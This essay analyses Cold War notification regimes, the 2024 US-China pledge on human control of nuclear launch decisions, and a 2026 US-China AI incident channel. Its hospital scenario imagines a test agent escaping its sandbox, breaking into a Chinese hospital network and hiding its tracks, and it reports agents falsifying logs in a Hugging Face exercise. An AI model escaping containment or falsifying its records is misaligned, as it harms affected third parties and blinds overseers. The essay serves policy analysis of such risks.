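Cyber incidents are also hard to turn into routine notifications, because a government that is breaking into a rival's computers wants nobody to know and can deny it for years. A government that is about to test a missile wants the other side to know, and cannot hide the launch anyway. From 2017 to 2022 the American centre recorded only 26 messages in its cyber category, which covers exchanges with Russia and with the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

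The American centre also used the OSCE network to tell other governments whom Washington blamed for a cyberattack. Its first such report concerned the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, which the United States attributed to Russian intelligence. Such reports may help allies protect themselves and may put pressure on the attacker, but they do little to reduce the risk of a clash between the United States and the country it accuses.

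### After New START

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did not immediately disrupt traffic between the centres, and each government sent more New START notices that year than in 2021. But the United States did not rely entirely on notices. After Putin put Russian nuclear forces on a "special duty regime", it postponed an intercontinental missile test that it could simply have announced.

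A year later Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine before Russia would return. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia stopped sending the data and notifications the treaty required, and that the United States later did the same. American officials kept sending notifications until June 2023, hoping to persuade Russia to resume.

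But both governments said they would keep notifying each other of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Daniel told Gottemoeller and Zhukov in July 2023 that operators were still testing the line every two hours.

Moscow's choice fits the idea of common aversion rather well. New START notices told Washington where Russian missiles and bombers were, so Russia could withhold them to apply pressure. Withholding launch notices would risk alarming Washington about a Russian missile, which would be dangerous for Russia too. Good relations therefore seem to have mattered much more for notices that mainly helped the other side than for those that also protected the sender.

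Without the notices that had stopped, the State Department could say only, in its compliance report for 2024, that Russia was "probably close" to the treaty's limit on deployed warheads during much of the year. Launch notices keep a test from looking like an attack, but they don't show either government how many weapons the other has ready.

The 1987 and 1988 agreements did not expire with New START in February 2026, because they are separate from it and have no end date. There is little public information about how regularly the two sides have exchanged launch notices since then. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would give the American centre a basis in law, and a Senate committee's proposal that defence officials brief Congress on nuclear and space risk-reduction measures involving Russia and China.

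Russia already exchanges notifications with China. Its centre in Moscow handles messages under agreements from 1996 and 1997 on military forces near their shared border, and the two countries also have a launch-notification agreement. China is therefore familiar with the practice, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov think its officials are not used to exchanging routine messages without constant oversight from their superiors. A Chinese duty officer who needs approval for every message might send an accurate warning too late to be useful.

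## The 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions

In the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, people rather than machines decided how Russia would respond. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a single sentence, which each government published in its own summary of the meeting. Unlike several of the Cold War agreements, it did not set up a communications link or an office.

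### What each government published

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English text of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has almost the same sentence, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". Neither sentence mentions AI. Reuters reporters Renshaw and Hunnicutt added the reference to AI in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, which is reasonable because the surrounding sentences are about AI.

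The sentences around the nuclear commitment differ between the two governments' readouts. The White House put the commitment between a sentence on the risks of AI systems and one on developing military AI prudently. The Chinese ministry mentioned neither topic, only international cooperation and AI "for good for all". In the Chinese-language version, in Nanhai Today's *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤* (2024), the commitment is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought the commitment's position near the end of the readout might reflect Chinese reluctance.

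That may be reading too much into the order of the text. Less than four hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which contains both missing points in nearly the same terms as the American text. Beijing had evidently accepted them but gave them less prominence.

Biden and Xi's statement is barely a confidence-building measure, since neither side has to send or announce anything. It has more in common with the declaratory pledges that Moscow favoured during the Cold War, though this time Washington asked for the pledge. It is not a treaty, and it does not define human control, set a date for further talks or give either government a way to check on the other.

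Lin (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted it. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to find out what part AI plays in a country's launch procedures, they would have to examine some of its most secret software, which the country could change after they left. They still wouldn't know whether the officers who use it ever question its advice.

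### How Washington and Beijing got there

The idea dates back to at least 2021, when a US commission on AI and national security recommended that major powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reports that the United States proposed the same wording to other governments in February 2023. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to TechSpot.

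Beijing had reasons to be wary of any nuclear discussion. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* reports that the Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had about 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States had about 1,770 deployed. A government with a smaller arsenal has more to lose by revealing where its weapons are and how it controls them. The first formal US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, apparently did not cover nuclear decisions. That July, Beijing suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

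That September, a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that included the Western wording on nuclear weapons. China attended but did not sign, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi agreed to the Lima statement after months of reported resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).

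A reporter in Lima asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether China had changed its position. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he replied that he couldn't speak for China and noted only that the two governments had no such agreement at their previous summit, in November 2023.

China may have agreed to the Lima statement because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul text covered actions that inform or carry out that decision. Washington therefore accepted a narrower promise from China than it had made itself. Beijing may also have found it easier to agree to one sentence with an American president than to join a long document that American allies had helped to write. Donald Trump had won the US election 11 days earlier, so Xi may have wanted to stabilize relations before a difficult transition.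 No public evidence shows which of these reasons mattered most.

### What each side thought the danger was

Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk that either country would let AI launch its missiles. He worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" to do with either technology. He called the statement a step in nuclear risk reduction, which he distinguished from arms control.

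Beijing explained its reasons less fully. When Xi discussed technology in Lima, he mainly objected to American export controls and defended China's right to development, much as Chinese officials had in Geneva. In a November 2025 white paper quoted by the Arms Control Association, the Chinese government described the military danger more clearly, writing that weapons should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

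A weapon could fire without permission, or a leader could give permission because a machine had misinformed him. The American phrase about "informing" decisions covers the second danger as well as the first. One line of a white paper can't establish China's whole threat assessment, but it would make sense for the two countries to differ here. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. A government that kept this pledge strictly would not launch on a warning alone, so a false alarm would be less dangerous. The United States keeps the option of launching before incoming missiles land, and American planners do not rely on the Chinese pledge.

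The two governments could agree in Lima despite this difference because both wanted to avoid a nuclear launch that no leader had chosen. They seem to have needed little else. No AI accident had frightened them both beforehand, which is evidence against the view that a shared fear has to come first. The evidence is weak, though, because the statement required them to give up so little.

### How a machine can shape a human decision

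In American usage, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack a target until a person has selected and authorised it, and "on the loop" if the weapon can act unless someone stops it. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on either definition. Both definitions cover only the last moments before an attack, while much of what determines a nuclear decision happens earlier.

| Stage | What AI could do | Does the 2022 Western pledge apply? | Does the Lima statement apply? |
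|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Decide whether a signal is a missile | Yes, if the step is critical | No |
| Advice | Rate the threat and rank the possible responses | Yes, if the step is critical | No |
| Decision | Order a launch | Yes | Yes |
| Execution | Pass on the order and assign targets | Yes, if the step is critical | Not clearly |

The 2022 pledge requires human control and involvement in these stages, but does not ban AI from any of them. Under the Lima wording, a government could automate its entire warning system and still keep its promise, as long as a person gave the final order.

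Participants in workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that parts of nuclear command systems already use AI, mainly for early warning and signal processing. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued that AI had become necessary because of the volume of sensor data, but insisted that a human must always make the decision. The Lima statement does not conflict with using AI in this way.

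The best-known example of human judgement stopping a nuclear alarm comes from the warning stage. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false and told his superiors so. He had no authority to launch anything, so a rule requiring human control of only the final launch decision would not have required a human in his role.

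A leader who receives a machine's warning also has to know how to interpret it. Suppose that a system detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on one night in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. Suppose too that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary night is one in ten million. The chance that an alarm is real is then

0.0000001 / (0.0000001 + 0.000001) ≈ 9%

Now suppose there is a crisis, and the chance of an attack that night is one in 10,000. The same alarm from the same system is about 99% likely to be real. These numbers are made up, but to interpret a real alarm, a leader would also need to estimate how likely the rival was to attack before it sounded. That estimate is a threat assessment. If the software's designers have built in a pessimistic estimate, the screen may show near-certainty, and a leader with a few minutes to respond may not think to ask where the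 figure came from.

Parke (2023), who leads a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, argues that it is not enough for a human to make the final decision. She quotes the psychologist John Hawley, who found that people are "very poor" at monitoring automated systems and intervening when they should. She also expects AI in sensors and targeting to shorten the time leaders have to decide.

AI might instead give officials more time to think, if it sorted data faster and they used the time saved that way. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recommends that AI support decisions without necessarily speeding them up. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshops took a similar view, worrying more about AI output that must be used too quickly to check than about output people have time to check. A useful US–China agreement might therefore specify how long a person must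 have to decide and what they must be able to see, but the Lima statement addresses neither.

### An easy promise or the start of a norm

If neither government was about to give the launch decision to a machine, neither gave up anything by promising not to. Leaders also have their own reasons to keep the decision, whatever their rivals do, because letting software launch missiles would mean losing control of the most important choice they could face. In Stein's terms, the promise is close to self-enforcing, but it reduces no risk if both governments would have kept humans in control anyway.

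A leader who fears that a surprise attack would kill him is an exception, because he might want missiles that can retaliate without him. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders if the leadership was dead, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. A government with a small arsenal and a powerful enemy might be tempted to do without the officers. The Lima statement has some value if it makes that choice harder, even if neither government is considering it now.

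People who think the statement established a norm can point to what governments have said since. Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance Trump would carry the agreement forward, but in May 2026 the Trump administration promised, in a report for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Russia made a similar statement for the same conference, and India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control. An American or Chinese official who wanted to automate a launch decision would now have to justify going back on what their president had affirmed.

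The 2026 American report repeats the language of American policy from 2022, including the reference to "informing and executing" decisions, rather than the narrower Lima wording. Washington was probably following its own policy. Russia objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The objection is correct, though it also suits a government that wants no limits.

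Sullivan also hoped the statement would lead to more work on nuclear risk. In July 2026, 20 months after Lima, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. At their 1985 summit, Reagan and Gorbachev had issued a declaration about nuclear war and also set experts to work on the risk-reduction centres, but Biden and Xi assigned no comparable task.

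### How the two governments voted at the United Nations

In late 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution demanded "human control and oversight" of those systems, a broader requirement than human control of the decision to fire. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

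The United States voted against the resolution, as did Russia, Britain, France and five other states, according to the United Nations. China is not on the UN's list of opponents. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (RSIS, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

These votes do not show that either government meant to break its word. Britain and France also voted no, although both had promised human control in 2022. Nuclear-armed states had other reasons to dislike the text. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by calling nuclear disarmament the only absolute guarantee against the use of nuclear weapons, a position few of them would want to endorse.

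The United States also objected to international rules on AI more generally. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats voted in committee against a separate resolution on military AI, though they had supported a similar one in 2024. They said it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The committee passed the resolution by 166 votes to 5, and it led to a meeting in Geneva in June 2026. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), this was the first gathering under UN auspices on military AI and international security, but it was an informal exchange of views rather than a negotiation.

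The United States and China were thus willing to affirm human control in their own words but not to support other countries' demand for it. This is common among great powers, and it means any definition of human control that binds them will probably have to come from talks between them.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi returned to the subject on 19 November 2026, when they met in Shenzhen around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where "SI" means AI (Rediff, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

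Voice of America, the American international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a different account, carried by Global Times (2026), in which Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributed these words to Xi alone and did not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons.

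The omission might mean little, since the Chinese foreign ministry also left military AI out of its first readout in 2024. But both governments soon put the Lima wording on military AI in writing, whereas the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is a television interview with one American official. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound more definite.

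Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it covers all military decisions, but it may also require less, since an officer who presses a key to accept a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it in any useful sense. Bessent also set two limits, one for "any" decision and one for "major" actions. The first cannot be meant literally, since warships have long carried automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

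Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing had objected. The leaders still talked about human control, although the dispute may have made details harder to discuss.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He said commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He expects deadly mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", which fits the view that rivals must share a fear before they can agree on safeguards. But Liao also wants experts to work out beforehand how an AI error could start or widen a war. American and Chinese officials could go through such scenarios together without first agreeing whose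 system was more likely to fail.

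## The US–China AI incident channel: what carries over from the Cold War and what does not

Researchers began adapting Cold War agreements to AI several years before the United States and China agreed on an incident channel. Most early proposals concerned armed forces. The 2026 channel came out of trade talks, and officials' remarks suggest it is mainly for accidents involving companies' AI systems.

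### What researchers proposed

In their 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous military machines, modelled on the 1972 naval rules. If a crewless ship swerves towards a destroyer, it may be following orders, or its software may have misread the situation, and even its own navy may not know which. Under such an agreement, each navy could write the rules into the software before the ship sailed and tell the other how the ship would react if approached. A navy can correct the software on all its ships at once, which Soviet admirals could not do with their young captains, but a mistake in that software would also affect all the ships at once.

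The US military is moving quickly towards crewless craft. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The accident-prevention memorandum that the American and Chinese militaries are negotiating would be a natural place for rules on such craft.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with general-purpose models instead. Their paper came out of a workshop held by OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It listed six measures:

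- crisis hotlines;
- sharing reports of incidents;
- published documents on what a model can do and how its developer tested it;
- marks that identify AI-generated content;
- joint exercises and attempts to make models misbehave; and
- sharing datasets and tests.

The paper also pointed out that private companies develop most of these models, so governments cannot carry out many of the measures alone. This may be the biggest difference from the Cold War, when the missiles, warships and warning radars all belonged to the state.

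Proposals became more specific as official talks approached. In autumn 2026, VOA asked several American experts what the channel should cover and got different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

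Triolo's trigger would produce many more messages than Chan's. Like the 1988 agreement on missile launches, it also has the advantage of depending on a matter of fact, in this case whether an agent entered a foreign computer, rather than on whether the harm was serious, which officials can argue about for days.

Chinese experts have also supported talks. Xiao Qian, writing in *Foreign Policy* in September 2026, argued that dialogue could help the two countries manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep their competition from causing a crisis, although it would not end the competition. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published the essay comparing naval encounter rules to seat belts for speeders. Support for AI dialogue is compatible with that essay's objection to naval rules, because an AI dialogue does not make it easier for American ships to patrol near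 China.

Unofficial meetings continued in the meantime. In October 2025, former officials and experts from both countries met in Beijing for the eighth time to discuss the digital economy and issued the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). These meetings are the nearest equivalent to the Pugwash conferences, though they include people from industry and cover commercial disputes as well as dangers.

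The legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine *Caixin* in November 2026 that incident notification is a good first step but works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments' next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such requirements would be closer to arms control than to confidence-building, since they would restrict what companies may release.

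### From a proposal to two announcements

Trump and Xi agreed to an official AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue but described its purpose only in general terms, such as contributing to "the progress of human civilization".

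On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty. Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted. China Daily's report on the day's talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal.

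The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. The two texts match almost word for word, except in what they call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The State Council kept using "AI". The difference has no practical effect, but it shows that two governments can agree on a text while using different terms for the technology it covers.

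There is another small difference in ChinaTechNews' quotations. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", and the State Council "in November".

Only five days passed between Bessent's proposal and the American announcement. In 1963 Moscow took nearly four months to accept the idea of the hotline, and negotiators then needed another two and a half months to settle the details. Beijing may have been more eager than Moscow was, or officials may have begun preparing before September, but Washington and Beijing also left the details for later.

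Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Besides the alert channel, he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command.

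The presidents were due to discuss the channel's details in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but public accounts of the meeting are mostly about human involvement in military decisions.

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, and that officials had met several times, online and in person, to settle the agenda and who would attend. As of 4 December, there seem to have been no reports on whether the round took place or what it produced. It may have been postponed, it may have produced nothing to announce, or the two sides may have decided to save the results for the presidents' next meeting, which both expected to be in Miami in December.

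### What the two governments have published

Officials have described the incidents that the channel covers in several ways.

| Date (2026) | Source of the wording | Which incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent's proposal | Those serious enough to be national security events |
| 25 September | White House | "SI incidents" |
| 26 September | State Council | "AI incidents" |
| 10 November | Bessent's speech | Serious incidents |

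None of these would tell an official on duty whether to send a message. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements also do not say who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. No deadline for sending or answering a warning has appeared either.

The 1963 memorandum did not define "emergency", and the hotline worked well enough without a definition. A president who wants to use a hotline can decide for himself what an emergency is, but a notification office needs a rule, because its staff are junior and are supposed to send messages without a political decision each time. The two governments have not said whether the AI channel will be a hotline or a notification office. Sisson's suggestion would require both, with a technical office for most incidents and a quick route to the leaders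 for the worst.

China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place under the US–China economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He led it. This arrangement may protect the channel from the disputes that have interrupted military contacts, since Beijing usually breaks those off over Taiwan while trade talks go on. But it also ties the channel to tariffs and export controls, which the two governments quarrel over more often.

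Finance and trade officials are also not the people who would recognise a cyberattack. A warning about an AI agent could get lost between a treasury and a hospital's network engineers, just as Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch was lost inside the Russian government.

### Do the two governments fear the same thing?

Officials on both sides have most readily mentioned the danger of misuse by other people. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described both governments as worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. This shared fear differs from the minimal shared premise, which concerns a clash between the two governments. Washington and Moscow both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and could have done so without believing that a war between them might start by accident.

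The two governments also disagree about where the misuse comes from. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Beijing sees American efforts to stay ahead as a large part of the problem, because they include restrictions on the chips China needs. In September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks had excluded controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Commerce Department tightened those controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting.

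Leaving chip controls out was probably the only way to get an agreement. Washington similarly separated the hotline from its disarmament plan in 1962. But the Soviet Union dropped its own demands only after the Cuban missile crisis, and Beijing still objects to the chip controls. It could raise them again whenever Washington wants something, as Chinese officials did in Geneva in 2024.

Neither government wants to slow down. Beijing has rejected a slowdown, and a country that is behind has reason to suspect any proposal that would keep it behind. Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He calls it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. These views do not rule out an incident channel, which would slow neither country down, and Trump has also said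 that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules. But they suggest that neither leader ranks AI accidents among the gravest dangers he faces.

Some evidence points to more agreement below the level of the leaders. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and found considerable overlap, for example in concern about the reliability of AI systems. A framework that a Chinese standards committee updated in September 2025 lists AI escaping human control among the possible dangers. Xiao also sees the two countries converging on the importance of AI safety, citing recent statements by the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Zhipu. However, company heads and standards committees do not decide whether to send a warning to Washington.

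It is therefore uncertain whether the two governments hold the minimal shared premise. Bessent came close to stating it when he spoke of preventing a misunderstanding between the two systems. Xi's appeal in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control is compatible with the premise but does not mention a clash with the United States. Beijing's agreement to the channel adds little evidence, because it required almost nothing of Beijing. Better evidence would be a Chinese official describing a specific AI accident that could bring the two countries into conflict, before any such accident had happened.

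Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel, according to VOA, that the September results might already be close to the most that relations allow. He thought dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks. If he is right, the channel might have to produce some of the shared view of the risks that others think it requires.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

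The following case is invented, but parts of it have happened. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Suppose an American company is testing how well a new AI agent can break into computers. The agent is supposed to reach only a set of dummy machines, but an engineer has made a mistake in the settings. On a Friday night in California, the agent finds a way onto the internet, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and copies files to look for passwords. This overloads the system that schedules surgeries, and the hospital goes back to paper, but nobody dies.

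**Detection.** In the Cold War, the side that caused an incident usually knew at once, because a captain feels a collision and an air force knows that it has launched a missile. In the hospital case, the victim's government might know about the incident days before the government that should report it. The hospital notices within the hour because its screens have stopped working, but the company may not notice until Monday, or later if the agent has hidden its actions. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, the records that engineers would use to find out.

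The company must then tell its own government, a step with no real Cold War counterpart. *Walker*'s captain reported his collisions to the navy that owned his ship. A company has customers and investors to consider, and its lawyers may well advise it to say nothing until it knows more.

The law puts only limited pressure on the US and China to set up an AI incident channel. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Several existing laws do part of this.

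| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | State emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours to an authority if life is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | State government | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | EU AI Office | Without undue delay |
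| China's cybersecurity incident rules, since November 2025 | Operators of networks in China | Chinese regulators or police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

The Californian law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that only delays operations might meet neither condition. Any report from the company would go to a state office, which may pass it to the federal government but does not have to. The European rules might not apply to a model that the company has not yet released.

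The Chinese rules require the hospital, not the American company, to report the incident, and they set a much shorter deadline. If the incident is serious enough for the rules to apply, Chinese officials could learn of it on the first day, while the company might lawfully tell American officials nothing for two weeks. A treaty between the two governments would not close this gap unless Washington also made American companies report faster.

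**The decision to notify.** If the company calls Washington on Monday, officials have to decide whether the incident is a national security event. Under Chan's approach it probably is, because a hospital stopped working, and under Triolo's it certainly is. But some officials will have reasons to delay notifying Beijing. The agent may have used a flaw in the hospital's software that nobody else knows about, and American intelligence agencies might want to keep it for themselves. A notice would also reveal to Beijing how capable an unreleased American model is. The company might fear that China would demand compensation.

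When Johnson used the hotline in 1967 to explain US aircraft movements to Moscow, Soviet ships could already see the planes, so his decision was easier than deciding whether to report an AI incident the other side may not have noticed. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement to report nuclear accidents is a closer precedent, because a government embarrassed by an accident could also stay silent about it.

The strongest reason to notify is that Beijing knows about the break-in already. Silence would hide the explanation but not the event.

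A useful incident notice could be short, giving the time, the network addresses the AI agent used, what the company believes the agent did, whether it has stopped, and the name of an engineer to call. The coded hotline messages of 1976, which left out blame, are a good model. An agreed form would also save translation time and leave lawyers less to dispute.

The difficulty is deciding how much to explain. To remove the agent's tools, the hospital needs to know how the agent got in. But that information would reveal the flaw, which anyone who received it could use against other hospitals, including American ones that run the same software. A missile-launch notice gives the time and place of a launch but reveals little about how to build the missile. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. One solution would be to send the basic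 facts at once and the technical details after the software's maker had fixed the flaw, but this would leave the hospital exposed for longer.

Chinese investigators now have to decide whether the break-in was an accident. They can check the times and addresses in the notice against the hospital's records, but a spy could have left the same traces, and a company's test would be a convenient excuse. If the agent falsified its logs, even an honest American account could be wrong, as Johnson's was when he relied on Israel's assurances about Syria. Cold War launch notices were easier to check, because a Soviet officer only had to watch where the missile went.

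An example with invented numbers can show how much a notice might help. Suppose Chinese analysts initially think one in five such break-ins is an accident and the rest are American intelligence operations. Their conclusion from receiving a notice, or not receiving one, then depends on how often they expect Washington to send one after an accident and how often after an intelligence operation.

| Washington sends a notice after | Chance of an accident if a notice comes | Chance of an accident if none comes |
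|---|---|---|
| 80% of accidents, 10% of operations | 67% | 5% |
| 80% of accidents, 50% of operations | 29% | 9% |
| 20% of accidents, 10% of operations | 33% | 18% |

If Washington reliably sends notices and is mostly honest, a notice should raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident from 20% to 67%, and silence should make an accident seem very unlikely. If Washington often sends false notices to cover its operations, a notice should raise the estimate much less. In the last row, the government is as honest as in the first but seldom hears from its companies. Its notices should raise Beijing's estimate almost as little as the dishonest government's do, so domestic reporting laws affect whether Beijing should believe Washington as well as how soon Beijing hears about an accident.

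The analysts' starting figure of 20% is part of their threat assessment. American analysts would presumably start with a much higher figure for an American company. The channel does not require the two governments to agree on this number, but if Beijing's figure were low enough, even a truthful notice would not convince analysts there. The US–Russian cyber channel of 2013 had a similar problem.

A notice is also more convincing if it arrives before Beijing complains, because a government caught spying would say it was an accident too. In this case the notice would arrive on Monday at the earliest, about three days after the hospital's screens went dark.

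An AI agent can do damage in minutes, too fast for diplomacy to prevent. But people would still decide how to respond to a break-in at a hospital's systems, and they would probably take days, so a notice that came too late to protect the hospital could still reach the Politburo before it decided. The danger is greater if the intrusion reaches something like a missile-warning network, where officers have only minutes, or if either country lets software strike back by itself. A message link between two treasuries would not help in either situation.

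### What negotiators could still borrow

Cold War measures do not solve the problem of private owners, but several of the simpler practices would suit the channel. An AI channel that carries only serious incidents might go unused for months, and the first real message could go to someone who had changed jobs. Regular test messages, like those between the risk-reduction centres, would prevent this without revealing anything.

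The two governments could also begin with incidents that are already public. Some of the experts who spoke to VOA suggested exchanging information about recent incidents as a modest goal for the November round. Going through a known case together would not require either side to reveal secrets, and it would show whether American and Chinese officials mean the same thing by "incident". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about how each country sees the risks was "the low-hanging fruit". That conversation may be harder to have than he thinks if the Chinese side again wants to talk about chips.

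The yearly naval review is the most promising precedent, but also the hardest to copy. The officers at those reviews were discussing their own captains, whereas in an AI review the people who know what went wrong would mostly be company engineers. American and Chinese companies would be reluctant to describe their failures to officials from a country whose companies compete with theirs. Each government could have its own officials speak for the companies, but only if the companies had told those officials what happened.
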